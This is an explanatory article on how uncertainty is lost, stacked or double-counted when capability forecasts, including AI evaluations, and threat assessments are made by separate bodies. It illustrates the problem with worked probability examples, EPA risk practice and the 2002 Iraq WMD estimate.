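# When capability forecasting and threat assessment are done by separate bodies

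## What is the difference between forecasting a capability and assessing a threat?

A capability forecast is an estimate of what a technology, or someone who has it, will be able to do, and by when. A threat assessment is a judgement of who is able and willing to cause a given harm, and how likely they are to try. Governments make both about missiles, diseases, computer attacks and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). They often give the two jobs to separate organisations, so the people who assess a threat have to build on measurements that others made.

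Either estimate can be wrong while the other is right. Engineers may correctly forecast that a state will have a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres by 2030, while analysts wrongly predict that the state will fire it. Forecasts about AI usually rest on capability evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do now, under stated conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute does this work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, and presents the results as showing what the most advanced systems can and cannot do.

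### The parts of a risk

In security work, risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its size, given the threat and the target's weaknesses. Analysts divide risk into parts because hardly anyone is expert in all of them. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) sets out an official American vocabulary, which four of the five terms below follow.

- *Capability* is the means to do something. An adversary's capability is the ability to attack by a particular method.
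- *Intent* is the desire or plan to carry out a type of attack, or to attack a type of target.
- *Opportunity* is access to a target at a moment when an attack could work.
- *Vulnerability* is a feature of the target that leaves it open to attack.
- *Consequence* is the effect of the event. Analysts commonly measure it in deaths and injuries, money, damage to an organisation's work, and psychological effects.

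The lexicon has no entry for "opportunity", an awkward term because it depends on both the attacker and the defender. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which assesses threats to the UK's computer systems, uses the word in its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged that poor security would almost certainly give capable state-linked groups and criminals more opportunity to misuse AI. This opportunity comes from the defender's weakness, which an analyst could classify as part of the threat or as a vulnerability, or mistakenly count as both.

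The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, contains the usual shorthand for how the parts combine:

Threat = Intent × Capability

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The multiplication signs carry a claim: if any factor is zero, so is the risk. A group that wants to poison a reservoir and has no poison poses no present threat to it, and neither does a chemist who has the poison and no wish to use it. DHS makes the scheme more exact by turning two of the terms into probabilities. Threat becomes the chance that someone attempts an attack, and vulnerability becomes the chance that the attack succeeds once somebody attempts it:

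P(successful attack) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

In the lexicon's worked example, a system faces a 5% chance of an attempted attack. The guards fail to stop an attack 10% of the time and the security equipment fails 30% of the time, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. The system also has a 20% chance of damage from a natural disaster, which brings the overall chance of damage to 20.12%. Doubling the chance of an attempted attack would raise that total only to 20.24%. The calculation holds only if guards and equipment fail independently, which isn't the case if an intruder bribes a guard to switch off the alarm.

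Attackers also adapt, unlike storms. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries who respond to a new barrier by changing their target, timing or method. The size of the possible harm can also attract attackers, so consequence affects intent. For such reasons, the Federation of American Scientists treats the formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence as a rule of thumb and warns against reading it as a literal equation. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) endorsed a looser version, in which risk is some function of the three but not necessarily their product.

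The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 national risk register, describes how officials assess a possible terrorist or cyber attack. They consider the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then combine all three into a single percentage. This is the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible form of the event, and they score its impact separately. The single percentage lets officials compare an attack with a flood, but it doesn't show whether a rise came from greater capability, stronger intent or a more vulnerable target.

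### From a lock-opening tool to a burglary

In an invented example, an engineer builds a hand tool that opens a common make of warehouse padlock. A testing laboratory buys fifty of the padlocks, and its locksmith opens forty-five of them in under two minutes each. This is a capability evaluation, and it shows a 90% success rate for a trained operator working in good light on new locks. The laboratory then forecasts that within a year a copy will sell for £40 and a beginner will be able to use it. The evidence so far consists of bench trials, drawings of the mechanism and manufacturing costs, and judging it requires engineers.

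All this shows that the tool can open the padlock. Police analysts assess whether someone will use it. They need to know which burglary crews work the district, whether those crews have heard of the tool, and whether they would prefer it to bolt cutters, which may open the same padlock in ten seconds. (Any advantage over bolt cutters is comparable to what analysts of AI call *uplift*, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI system.) From informants' reports, seized equipment, arrest records and talk on criminal forums, the police analysts estimate a 10% chance that somebody will try the tool on a given warehouse in the coming year.

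That 10% is a different kind of number from the laboratory's 90%. The locksmith counted successes over repeated trials. The police cannot repeat the same year many times and count the outcomes, so their figure is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. DHS accepts such estimates for events that have rarely or never happened, and notes that counting alone generally cannot give precise figures for them.

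The warehouse's security manager estimates the vulnerability, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A beginner working in the dark opens the padlock perhaps six times in ten, and the alarm and night guard miss half of all intruders, so that chance is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. The owner and the insurer estimate the consequence, a loss of £200,000 in stock. At 0.1 attempts a year, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.3 × £200,000, or £6,000 a year.

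If the owner had read only the laboratory's report and multiplied 90% by the value of the stock, the result would have been £180,000, which is thirty times too high. The laboratory made no mistake, but its figure was about padlocks, and the owner would have been using it to estimate the risk from burglars.

The owner may not need a precise threat assessment. Suppose a better lock costs £2,400 a year and defeats the tool completely. The lock pays for itself if the chance of an attempt is above 4%, because 4% × 0.3 × £200,000 = £2,400. DHS calls this break-even analysis, and it means the police only need to judge whether the chance is above or below 4%. It doesn't predict how the burglars will respond to the lock. They may go back to bolt cutters or move on to the warehouse next door, and then the police need to start again.

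### Why governments split the work

The most obvious reason for separate bodies is that the two jobs require different skills. Designing a fair test of an AI model and judging the intentions of a hostile state each take years to learn, and few people can do both. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff with backgrounds in industry, academic and non-profit laboratories. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports intelligence assessment across the British government, describes a profession of over 1,700 intelligence analysts.

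Secrecy on both sides also keeps the groups apart. Developers let the institute test models before release, but they have commercial reasons to limit who hears about the weaknesses it finds. The NCSC bases its judgements on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. An engineer without a security clearance cannot read the classified intelligence, which often contains the evidence of intent.

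One argument for keeping the two bodies separate is that an organisation that measures a danger and also argues for money to counter it has a motive to bias the measurement. Two organisations can check each other, provided that readers learn where they disagree. Under British standards, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads the analysts' profession, expects analysts to tell their customers about significant differences between departments that they cannot resolve. A merged body might settle such a difference internally without any minister learning of it.

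Legal mandates and long custom are a further barrier. Intelligence services study foreign states, terrorists and criminals, and by convention they do not study their own side's forces. A full account of risk has to compare an attacker's strengths with a defender's weaknesses. Military planners call that comparison net assessment, and governments have tended to place it outside the intelligence services. AI testers face a different constraint. The institute gets early access to models by collaborating with the companies that make them, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes its position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation. Developers might be less forthcoming with a tester that became a regulator.

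In practice, the two jobs overlap. The AI Security Institute says its job includes informing policymakers about risks as well as capabilities, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Threat assessors also have to forecast what tools will do. In November 2026, Britain's cyber chief warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, its notice of that warning, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. The warning combines a capability forecast with judgements about attackers and the weakness of their targets.

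### Putting probability into words

British intelligence analysts usually express likelihood in words, and a scale called the probability yardstick assigns each word a range of probabilities. According to the UK government, Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's analytical arm, developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now use an updated version. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) lists the current ranges.

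| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to about 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to about 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to about 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to about 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. Fixed ranges also discourage analysts from writing that something "might" happen, which commits them to nothing.

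Gaps of about five percentage points separate each term's range from the next, and no term covers an estimate that falls in a gap, such as 22% or 52%. The six gaps together take up about 30 points of the scale. Most of the limits are approximate, so an analyst can round to the nearest term, but two analysts who both estimate 22% may round in opposite directions.

Verbal probabilities are also hard to calculate with, because each phrase covers a range. If the police in the padlock case had reported an attempt as "highly unlikely", the warehouse's expected loss could have been anywhere from £6,000 to £12,000. If they had written "remote chance", the owner could not have decided about the new lock, because the 4% break-even point falls within the range of probabilities that phrase covers.

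Alongside the probability term from the yardstick, analysts give a confidence rating of high, moderate or low to show how firm the grounds for the estimate are. They base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. A burglary may be "unlikely" with high confidence after ten years of steady crime figures, or "unlikely" with low confidence because the tool went on sale last week. A reader who sees only the word "unlikely" cannot tell that the second estimate is much more likely to change.

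### Who does which job

The AI Security Institute had been part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up in July 2026. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) describes how DSIT merged with the business department and digital policy returned to the culture department. In September, Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026) reported that ministers had admitted parts of the old department still had no department to move to.

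In the Cabinet Office announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026), ministers confirmed that the institute was continuing its testing with the latest generation of models. They also described joint work by the institute and the NCSC on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The table gives each body's main job as of December 2026.

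| Country | Body | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Tests what advanced AI models can do and informs policymakers |
| UK | National Cyber Security Centre | Assesses who threatens the country's computer systems, and how |
| UK | Government Office for Science | Advises ministers on science and runs long-range foresight studies |
| UK | Cabinet Office | Assembles the national risk assessment from departments' ratings |
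| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests AI models from within the Department of Commerce |
| US | National Security Agency | Gathers foreign signals intelligence, protects sensitive networks and has a new role in AI testing |
| US | Intelligence analysts in several agencies | Judge the aims and abilities of foreign states and groups |

When one of these bodies passes a finding to another, the handoff is open to three errors. Lost nuance means that conditions and doubts disappear on the way, as when "a trained locksmith opened 90% of new padlocks in good light" becomes "the tool opens the lock". Lag is the time between a change in capability and the threat assessment that takes it into account. For example, the £40 copy goes on sale in March while the police are still using an assessment they wrote the previous autumn. Double-counting means allowing twice for the same doubt,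 or treating one piece of evidence as two. The laboratory lowers its estimate because beginners may fumble with the tool, and the police, who do not know this, lower theirs again for the same reason.

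## How does uncertainty get lost or counted twice between two bodies?

Uncertainty can get lost when one body passes on its inferences without the evidence behind them. The organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon called this *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993). Suppose a laboratory runs 400 trials on an AI model and sends a ministry two pages, because no one at the ministry has time to read the logs. The ministry learns that the model can find flaws in software, but not that it failed in 150 of the trials or that the software was ten years old.

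Absorption is useful, since an organisation would get little done if its members all re-examined each other's evidence. But it means the ministry must rely mostly on its trust in the laboratory. It also gives the laboratory considerable influence, because everyone further along treats its inference as a fact. A doubtful reader in the same organisation could ask how the inference was made, but secrecy often prevents this between separate organisations.

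### How doubts drop out of a message

*A Study of Organizational Information Search, Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval* (1986), George Huber's review for the US Army, distinguishes summarising a message, which shortens it but keeps its meaning, from modifying it, which changes the meaning. Replacing a column of figures with an average is an example of summarising. The research that Huber and his co-author Richard Daft collected suggests that messages are modified because officials exaggerate data that flatter them, overloaded staff drop detail, and senders smooth over gaps to make a message coherent or to spare the reader distress. The more levels a message passes through, the more it tends to change.

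Their most vivid case is a chain of orders from the Vietnam War in 1967. Division headquarters told a brigade never to burn down hamlets. The brigade told a battalion to burn none unless it was absolutely convinced that Viet Cong fighters were inside. The battalion told an infantry company to burn the hamlet if it thought any were there, and the company commander simply ordered the troops to burn it. The required standard of proof fell from near certainty to suspicion, and then vanished. (Huber took the story from a 1972 work about an incident that a reporter had witnessed, so it may have lost some qualifications of its own.)

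*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) measured this kind of loss in experiments with more than 5,000 online participants. Some heard a one-minute economic forecast and could earn a bonus for passing it on faithfully in a recorded voice message. Others heard either the original or the retelling and reported what they believed. The researchers varied both the forecast, which predicted a rise or a fall, and its reliability, through cues such as the speaker's confidence, credentials and sources. Retelling reduced listeners' sensitivity to the forecast by 34% and to its reliability by 91%.

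When the researchers asked, the people who had retold the forecasts could say how reliable the forecasts were, and they considered this as important as the forecasts themselves. It hadn't come to mind while they were talking. When the researchers put a reminder on the screen to mention both, the gap disappeared.

Weak forecasts also came out sounding firmer, and strong ones weaker, so a lost caveat doesn't always lead to alarm. A capability finding based on months of careful testing may end up with no more weight than one from a rushed afternoon. These participants were speaking from memory, though, and analysts who write with the original report open should lose less.

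According to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology, some experts leave out their uncertainty because they feel that stating it would claim more precision than they have, so decision makers have to guess how strong the evidence is. Even when experts do report their uncertainty, institutions may not know how to use it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a study of systems built on large language models, found little guidance on how evidence of uncertainty should affect the conditions for deploying a system.

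### When each step is only likely

In another invented example, a testing institute thinks it 70% likely that a new AI model can write software that disables a water company's pumps. An intelligence agency thinks it 70% likely that, if the model can do this, a certain criminal group will get hold of it. The police think it 70% likely that the group, once it has such a model, will attack within a year. On the UK's probability yardstick, each of these judgements is "likely". The chance that all of them hold is

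0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

or 34%, which the yardstick calls "unlikely". All three bodies can be right to write "likely" while the attack they describe remains unlikely.

It is a mistake to build one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Analysts call this *layering*, and investigators found it in the 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons. The table shows how much layering matters here.

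| What the reader treats as settled | Apparent chance of the attack | Yardstick term |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | Unlikely |
| The model can disable the pumps | 49% | Realistic possibility |
| The model can disable the pumps and the group has it | 70% | Likely |

If the bodies send words instead of numbers, the reader cannot even recover the 34%. "Likely" covers about 55% to 75%, so the probability of a chain of three "likely" steps can be anywhere from 17% to 42%.

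The multiplication works only if each figure is the chance that a judgement holds given that the earlier ones do. If each body had instead given 70% for its own judgement regardless of the others, the chance that all three hold could be anywhere from 10%, if no two ever fail at once, to 70%, if they all hold or all fail together. The 34% also covers only one route to an attack, so it underestimates the overall danger if there are others. If there is a 10% chance that the group attacks by some other means when any of the three judgements fails, the overall chance of an attack is 0.343 + (0.657 × 0.1), or 41%.

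In its May 2025 assessment of AI, the NCSC saw a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, assuming that security measures lag behind or stay the same. It gave no probability for that assumption. If the assumption were 70% likely, the chance of both the lag and the greater vulnerability would be about 28% to 35%, which is "unlikely". Repeating the judgement without the assumption would then raise it from "unlikely" to a "realistic possibility".

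The combined probability falls much less when each step is very likely. The NCSC also judged that AI will almost certainly shorten the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation, and that this is highly likely to add to the threat to critical infrastructure. Multiplying the probability ranges for those two terms gives about 76% to 90%, barely different from the range for "highly likely" alone.

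### Caution on top of caution

Organisations that fear missing a danger often pass on a deliberately high figure. A common choice is the 95th percentile, which the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding.

Suppose a health service wants to know how many doses of an antidote to stock against a chemical attack. A weapons laboratory estimates how many kilograms the attackers could make, a weather agency estimates how many people each kilogram would reach, and a medical institute estimates how many doses each person would need. The health service multiplies the three estimates to get the number of doses. Each body has a median estimate, which the truth is equally likely to be above or below, and the product of the medians is 1,000 doses. Each body's 95th percentile is three times its median. If all three report their 95th percentiles, the

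 health service gets 3 × 3 × 3 × 1,000, or 27,000 doses.

This is far above the 95th percentile for the number of doses, because independent factors are seldom all high at once. We can calculate how far above by treating each factor as lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Lognormal distributions are commonly used for quantities that cannot be negative and whose estimates might be off by a multiple, such as a factor of three. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the calculation is then as follows.

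1. Call the standard deviation of each logarithm σ. A 95th percentile lies 1.645σ above the median.
2. Three 95th percentiles added together lie 3 × 1.645σ, or 4.935σ, above the median of the total.
3. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total has a variance of 3σ² and a standard deviation of √3σ, or 1.732σ.
4. The stacked figure therefore lies 4.935 ÷ 1.732, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median.

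A normally distributed quantity falls below that point about 99.8% of the time. Each body meant to accept a 1 in 20 chance of guessing too low, but the stacked figure has only about a 1 in 460 chance of being too low. The true 95th percentile is 6,700 doses, a quarter of what the health service would buy. Since σ cancels out in the last step, the stacked figure lies at the 99.8th percentile however large the bodies' uncertainty is, provided it is the same for each. Two bodies doing the same would reach the 99th percentile.

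The result changes if the factors are correlated. For example, none of the bodies may know which chemical the attackers would use, and one candidate may be easy to make, spread well and need heavy treatment. If the attackers used that one, all the estimates would be too low. If each pair of logarithms has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 3σ²(1 + 2ρ), and the stacked figure lies 2.85 ÷ √(1 + 2ρ) standard deviations above the median.

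| Correlation (ρ) | Percentile of the 27,000 doses | Chance of needing more | True 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 6,700 doses |
| 0.25 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 10,300 doses |
| 0.5 | 97.8th | 1 in 46 | 14,700 doses |
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 27,000 doses |

Stacking does not exaggerate the result if the factors are perfectly correlated, but negative correlation makes the exaggeration worse. If attackers who make more of the chemical make it less potent, and similar trade-offs link the other factors with a correlation of −0.25, the chance of needing more than 27,000 doses falls below 1 in 30,000. A model that simulates all the factors together can account for these correlations, but somebody has to supply them. The health service cannot work them out from three numbers. It needs to know what each body was unsure about, which the bodies did not pass on.

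Counting a doubt twice can also make a danger look smaller. In the padlock example, suppose the laboratory had already allowed for beginners and reported 60% instead of 90%. If the warehouse manager didn't know this and took off another third for the same reason, the figure would drop to 40% and the expected loss from £6,000 to £4,000. The better lock, at £2,400 a year, would then seem worth buying only if the chance of an attempted burglary were above 6%, although the true break-even point is 4%. If the police put the chance at 5%, the owner would wrongly turn down the lock.

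### One test result in two reports

Two bodies can double-count evidence as easily as doubt. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new AI model can break into a hospital's network unaided. Testers then give the model an exam. Models with the ability pass 80% of the time, and models without it pass 20% of the time, through luck or because the answers leaked into their training data. The *likelihood ratio* of a pass is the first rate divided by the second, which here is 4.

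Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, multiplies the odds that a model has the ability by the ratio of the two pass rates, here 80% to 20%, or 4. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so when the model passes, the odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 31%. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have the ability and 80 of those pass, while 900 lack it and 180 of those pass. So 80 of the 260 models that pass have the ability, which is again 31%.

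Now suppose the testers publish their result, and an intelligence agency repeats it in its own assessment without naming the source. A minister's adviser reads both documents and updates twice, although there was only one test. The odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%, which moves the adviser from "unlikely" to "likely".

The 64% would be correct if another laboratory had run a fresh exam of the same quality and the model had passed again. Many cases fall in between, such as when the other laboratory reuses some of the questions. The adviser then has to estimate how much more likely a model with the ability is to pass the second exam than a model without it, given that both passed the first. If that ratio is 1.5, the odds become 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. If the second report is a copy, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%.

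Designers of early reasoning software faced the same problem. *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty* (2013) describes a program that receives a radio report and a news report and must decide whether they are separate evidence. It first assumes they are, because that is probable enough, but keeps checking whether they share a source. If it finds that they do, it withdraws the separate evidence for the news report and bases both reports on the radio's source. The program can do this because it records which evidence supports which conclusion.

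The adviser has only two conclusions to compare and no such record, so uncertainty absorption leads to double-counting as well as lost doubt. A single well-publicised test could reach the NCSC's analysts by several routes, and they can discount the repeats only if they can trace each report to its origin.

### Caution in the regulation of chemicals

Environmental regulators argued about stacked caution long before anyone tested AI models. The Harvard economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risk of cancer from pollutants. The agency looked for a "plausible upper bound", and its staff chose assumptions that tended to raise the estimate at one step after another:

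- They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, although few did.
- For the most exposed person, they imagined someone who was born and died at the most polluted spot and never left it, even to go indoors.
- They converted doses from animals to humans by surface area instead of weight, which makes the risk about 13 times higher when the data come from mice.
- They counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, and used results from the most sensitive strain of animal.

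Choices that each look prudent can combine into a large overestimate. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cite a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

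Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection was that uneven exaggeration puts dangers in the wrong order. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If a regulator bans B and farmers switch to A, more people will get cancer. They also expected policy makers who noticed the inflation to discount the figures by guesswork, by amounts unrelated to the actual exaggeration.

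Some later evidence supports them. Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* describes proposals to re-evaluate particular chemicals, including arsenic, dioxin and a solvent used to decaffeinate coffee. All the proposals lowered the estimated risk, generally about tenfold. Unbiased estimates should be revised up about as often as down. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because companies have more reason to request a re-evaluation when an estimate seems too high.

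Other regulators disputed the charge. The Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter replying to the article, objected that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had relied on best estimates rather than upper bounds. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, OSHA's director of health standards questioned the view in Congress that risk experts were overcautious. The criticism applies better to the EPA's cancer estimates, which supply most of its evidence, than to regulators in general.

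Cautious assumptions may also make up for harms that an estimate leaves out. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves give the example of the EPA's estimate of how many heart disease deaths it could prevent by removing lead from petrol. The EPA counted only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data covered only them. Lead was presumably harming other people too, so a margin for caution would have moved the estimate closer to the truth.

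### Who should apply the caution?

The usual defence of caution is that a miss costs more than a false alarm. This is often true, and its effect on a decision is easy to calculate. If p is the chance of an attack, M the cost of failing to prepare for one and F the cost of preparing for nothing, then preparing is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as saying that p exceeds F ÷ (F + M). If a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm, officials should prepare whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%. The defence succeeds, but it justifies a low threshold for action and gives no reason to report a 3% chance as 10%. Nichols and Zeckhauser drew the line in the same place: scientists should estimate the risk as accurately as they can, and policy makers should decide openly how much caution to add.

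In the antidote example, suppose each missing dose is 19 times as bad as each spare one. The stock with the lowest expected loss is then the 95th percentile of the number needed, because 19 ÷ (19 + 1) is 95%. The same rule can be used to work out the ratio implied by any cautious figure. A stock of 27,000 doses, at the 99.8th percentile, makes sense only if a missing dose is about 455 times as bad as a spare one. Each body applied a ratio of 19 to 1, and the health service ended up with a ratio of 455 to 1 that nobody had chosen.

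A testing laboratory also can't know what its readers have at stake. A hospital might accept twenty false alarms to avoid one missed attack, while a toy shop might accept only two. Both can use an unadjusted probability, but one adjusted for the hospital will mislead the shop.

It may not be clear which direction of error is more cautious. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the rule of taking precautions against uncertain dangers "offers no guidance at all", because both acting and failing to act usually carry risks. The NCSC expects AI to help both people who secure computer systems and people who attack them. If testers exaggerate what a model can do for attackers and ministers therefore restrict it, defenders may lose a tool they need.

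The case for applying caution once, when the decision is made, is therefore good, but it depends on what the decision-maker is told. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted the decision-maker to use the expected value, the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. In their example, scientists give a 90% chance that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes one per 10,000. The expected value is 1.9 per 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious estimate of 10 per 100,000 and nearly twice the most likely value.

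An average is enough when each person either gets cancer or doesn't and the cases are scattered, but it isn't enough for stocking the antidote. If the factors are independent, the expected need is about 1,950 doses, and a health service that stocked exactly that many would run out in 28% of attacks. Hospitals that could treat 1,000 casualties over a year may also be unable to treat them in one afternoon. A decision maker facing that sort of harm needs to know the whole spread of possible outcomes.

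Scientists can't always supply a neutral estimate either. Nichols and Zeckhauser conceded that for some steps, such as scaling from animals to humans, nobody could objectively say how probable each assumption was. They suggested collecting subjective probabilities from several experts, and called the full method a long-range goal. Eight years later, the National Academies' *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) observed that the EPA had only recently begun to address specifically how to deal with risk under uncertainty. If ministers are given a wide range with no probabilities attached, they have to make the scientific judgement themselves.

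Some caution also enters before anyone has a number to adjust. A Mercatus Center paper on US regulation describes how risk assessments come to include policy choices, which science can inform but not settle. AI testers make comparable choices when they decide how many attempts a model gets and how skilled its human partner should be. They can't avoid these choices, but they can tell readers which ones they made on the cautious side.

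Analysts who expect blame for missed attacks, but not for false alarms, also have a reason to keep shading their figures toward caution whatever the rule. If the person deciding believes the rule is working and adds a margin, that margin goes on top of the analysts' own. A reader given the figure of 27,000 doses labelled "cautious estimate" cannot safely correct it, because three bodies may each have tripled a median of 1,000, or one body may have tripled a median of 9,000.

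## What happened when weapons analysts and country analysts worked apart on Iraq?

In October 2002, less than six months before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. These estimates are the agencies' most authoritative joint judgements, and most of the main claims in this one were false.

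Three reviews examined how this happened. The first was the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, former senior intelligence officers on contract to the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the agencies, wrote *Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (2005). The fullest account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), by a panel that reported to the President. The table compares the estimate's main claims with what the Iraq Survey Group found when it searched the country after the invasion.

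| Subject | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most agencies thought Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if left unchecked | Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme after 1991 |
| Biological weapons | Iraq had them, along with mobile factories | No stocks and no mobile factories |
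| Chemical weapons | Iraq had restarted production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, with no credible sign of later production |
| Drones | Iraq was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents | The drones were for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Iraq had missiles that flew beyond the UN limit of 150 kilometres, and a few dozen hidden Scuds | The missiles did exceed the limit, but Iraq had no Scuds after 1991 |

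### Two sets of analysts

Kerr and colleagues found that the agencies' technical work on weapons and their work on Iraqi politics and culture had stayed "largely distinct and separate". Technically trained analysts judged what Iraq was building, while country analysts wrote about Saddam Hussein's hold on power and the country's ethnic and tribal factions. Hardly anyone asked how one subject affected the other, and colleagues with broader knowledge of Iraq did not review the weapons analysts' work.

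The agencies divided the estimate along similar lines. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, four national intelligence officers, who each oversee analysis of a subject or region, shared the work. One took nuclear weapons and missiles, another chemical weapons and drones, and a third biological weapons. The officer for the Near East and South Asia covered regional reactions, some questions of military doctrine, and whether Iraq might use terrorists to deliver its weapons. The estimate had a section for each type of weapon and one for delivery systems, but none on whether Saddam might have given up the weapons.

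The officers had less than three weeks to write the estimate, because Congress was about to debate the war. They started from the text of earlier papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produced the estimate told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". The Commission thought the deadline was unfortunate but doubted it had much effect on the conclusions.

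Kerr and colleagues found it ironic that policy makers deferred to the weapons analysts, who were wrong, and apparently paid little attention to the country analysts, who had accurately forecast how Iraq's factions would react to the fall of Saddam. Policy makers deferred to the weapons analysts because secret information and technical skill seemed to give those analysts unique expertise.

### Doubts that dropped out

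The claim about chemical weapons is the clearest case of layering. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted that analysts often have to build on earlier judgements, and objected only to the loss of the doubts. The Commission set out the reasoning that led from a type of lorry to a revived weapons programme:

1. Satellite pictures showed a distinctive tanker lorry, the Samarra type, at suspected weapons sites.
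2. Iraq had regularly used these lorries for chemical weapons in the late 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War, so their presence suggested chemical weapons.
3. The lorries appeared so often that Iraq must already have issued chemical weapons to its forces.
4. To have done that, Iraq must have restarted production within the past year.

The second step was wrong, and everything after it depends on it. The tankers could have been there to supply water or put out fires. After the war, imagery analysts looked again at a barracks that had shown some of the strongest signs of chemical weapons, and concluded that they had been watching ordinary maintenance and logistics.

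The committee also traced the figure of up to 500 tonnes to the lorries, but the Commission's more detailed account gives a different origin. In 1999 the agencies had estimated that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes, mainly because of discrepancies in its accounts of its old stocks. The new range started at 100 tonnes, and its upper limit came from practical considerations, such as the size of Iraq's stockpile before the Gulf War. The lorries were evidence for another claim, that Iraq had added "much" of the total in the past year. The agencies admitted in the same document that they had little specific information about the stockpile.

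Analysts' confidence about one weapon also raised their confidence about another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then reports arrived of mobile biological weapons factories, and the analysts reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Readers of the estimate saw "high confidence" in both claims and could not tell that the chemical claim depended partly on the biological one.

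The analysts who studied the lorries didn't know how many more pictures the satellites were taking. Until 2000, the United States had used its satellites over Iraq mainly to support pilots patrolling the no-fly zones. It then shifted them to suspected weapons sites, and satellite coverage of those sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, with a large expansion in March 2002. That same month, analysts began to see what they took for new shipments of chemical weapons. Satellites had not regularly photographed some of the depots before, so nobody knew how much traffic was normal there.

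Suppose tanker lorries visit a depot on one day in five. Ten pictures a month, each taken on a different day, will show them about twice, and twenty-five will show them about five times, although nothing at the depot has changed. Analysts can correct for this by dividing the number of sightings by the number of pictures, but only if they know how many pictures were taken. The Commission concluded that at least part of the apparent increase may have arisen this way, but could not establish how much.

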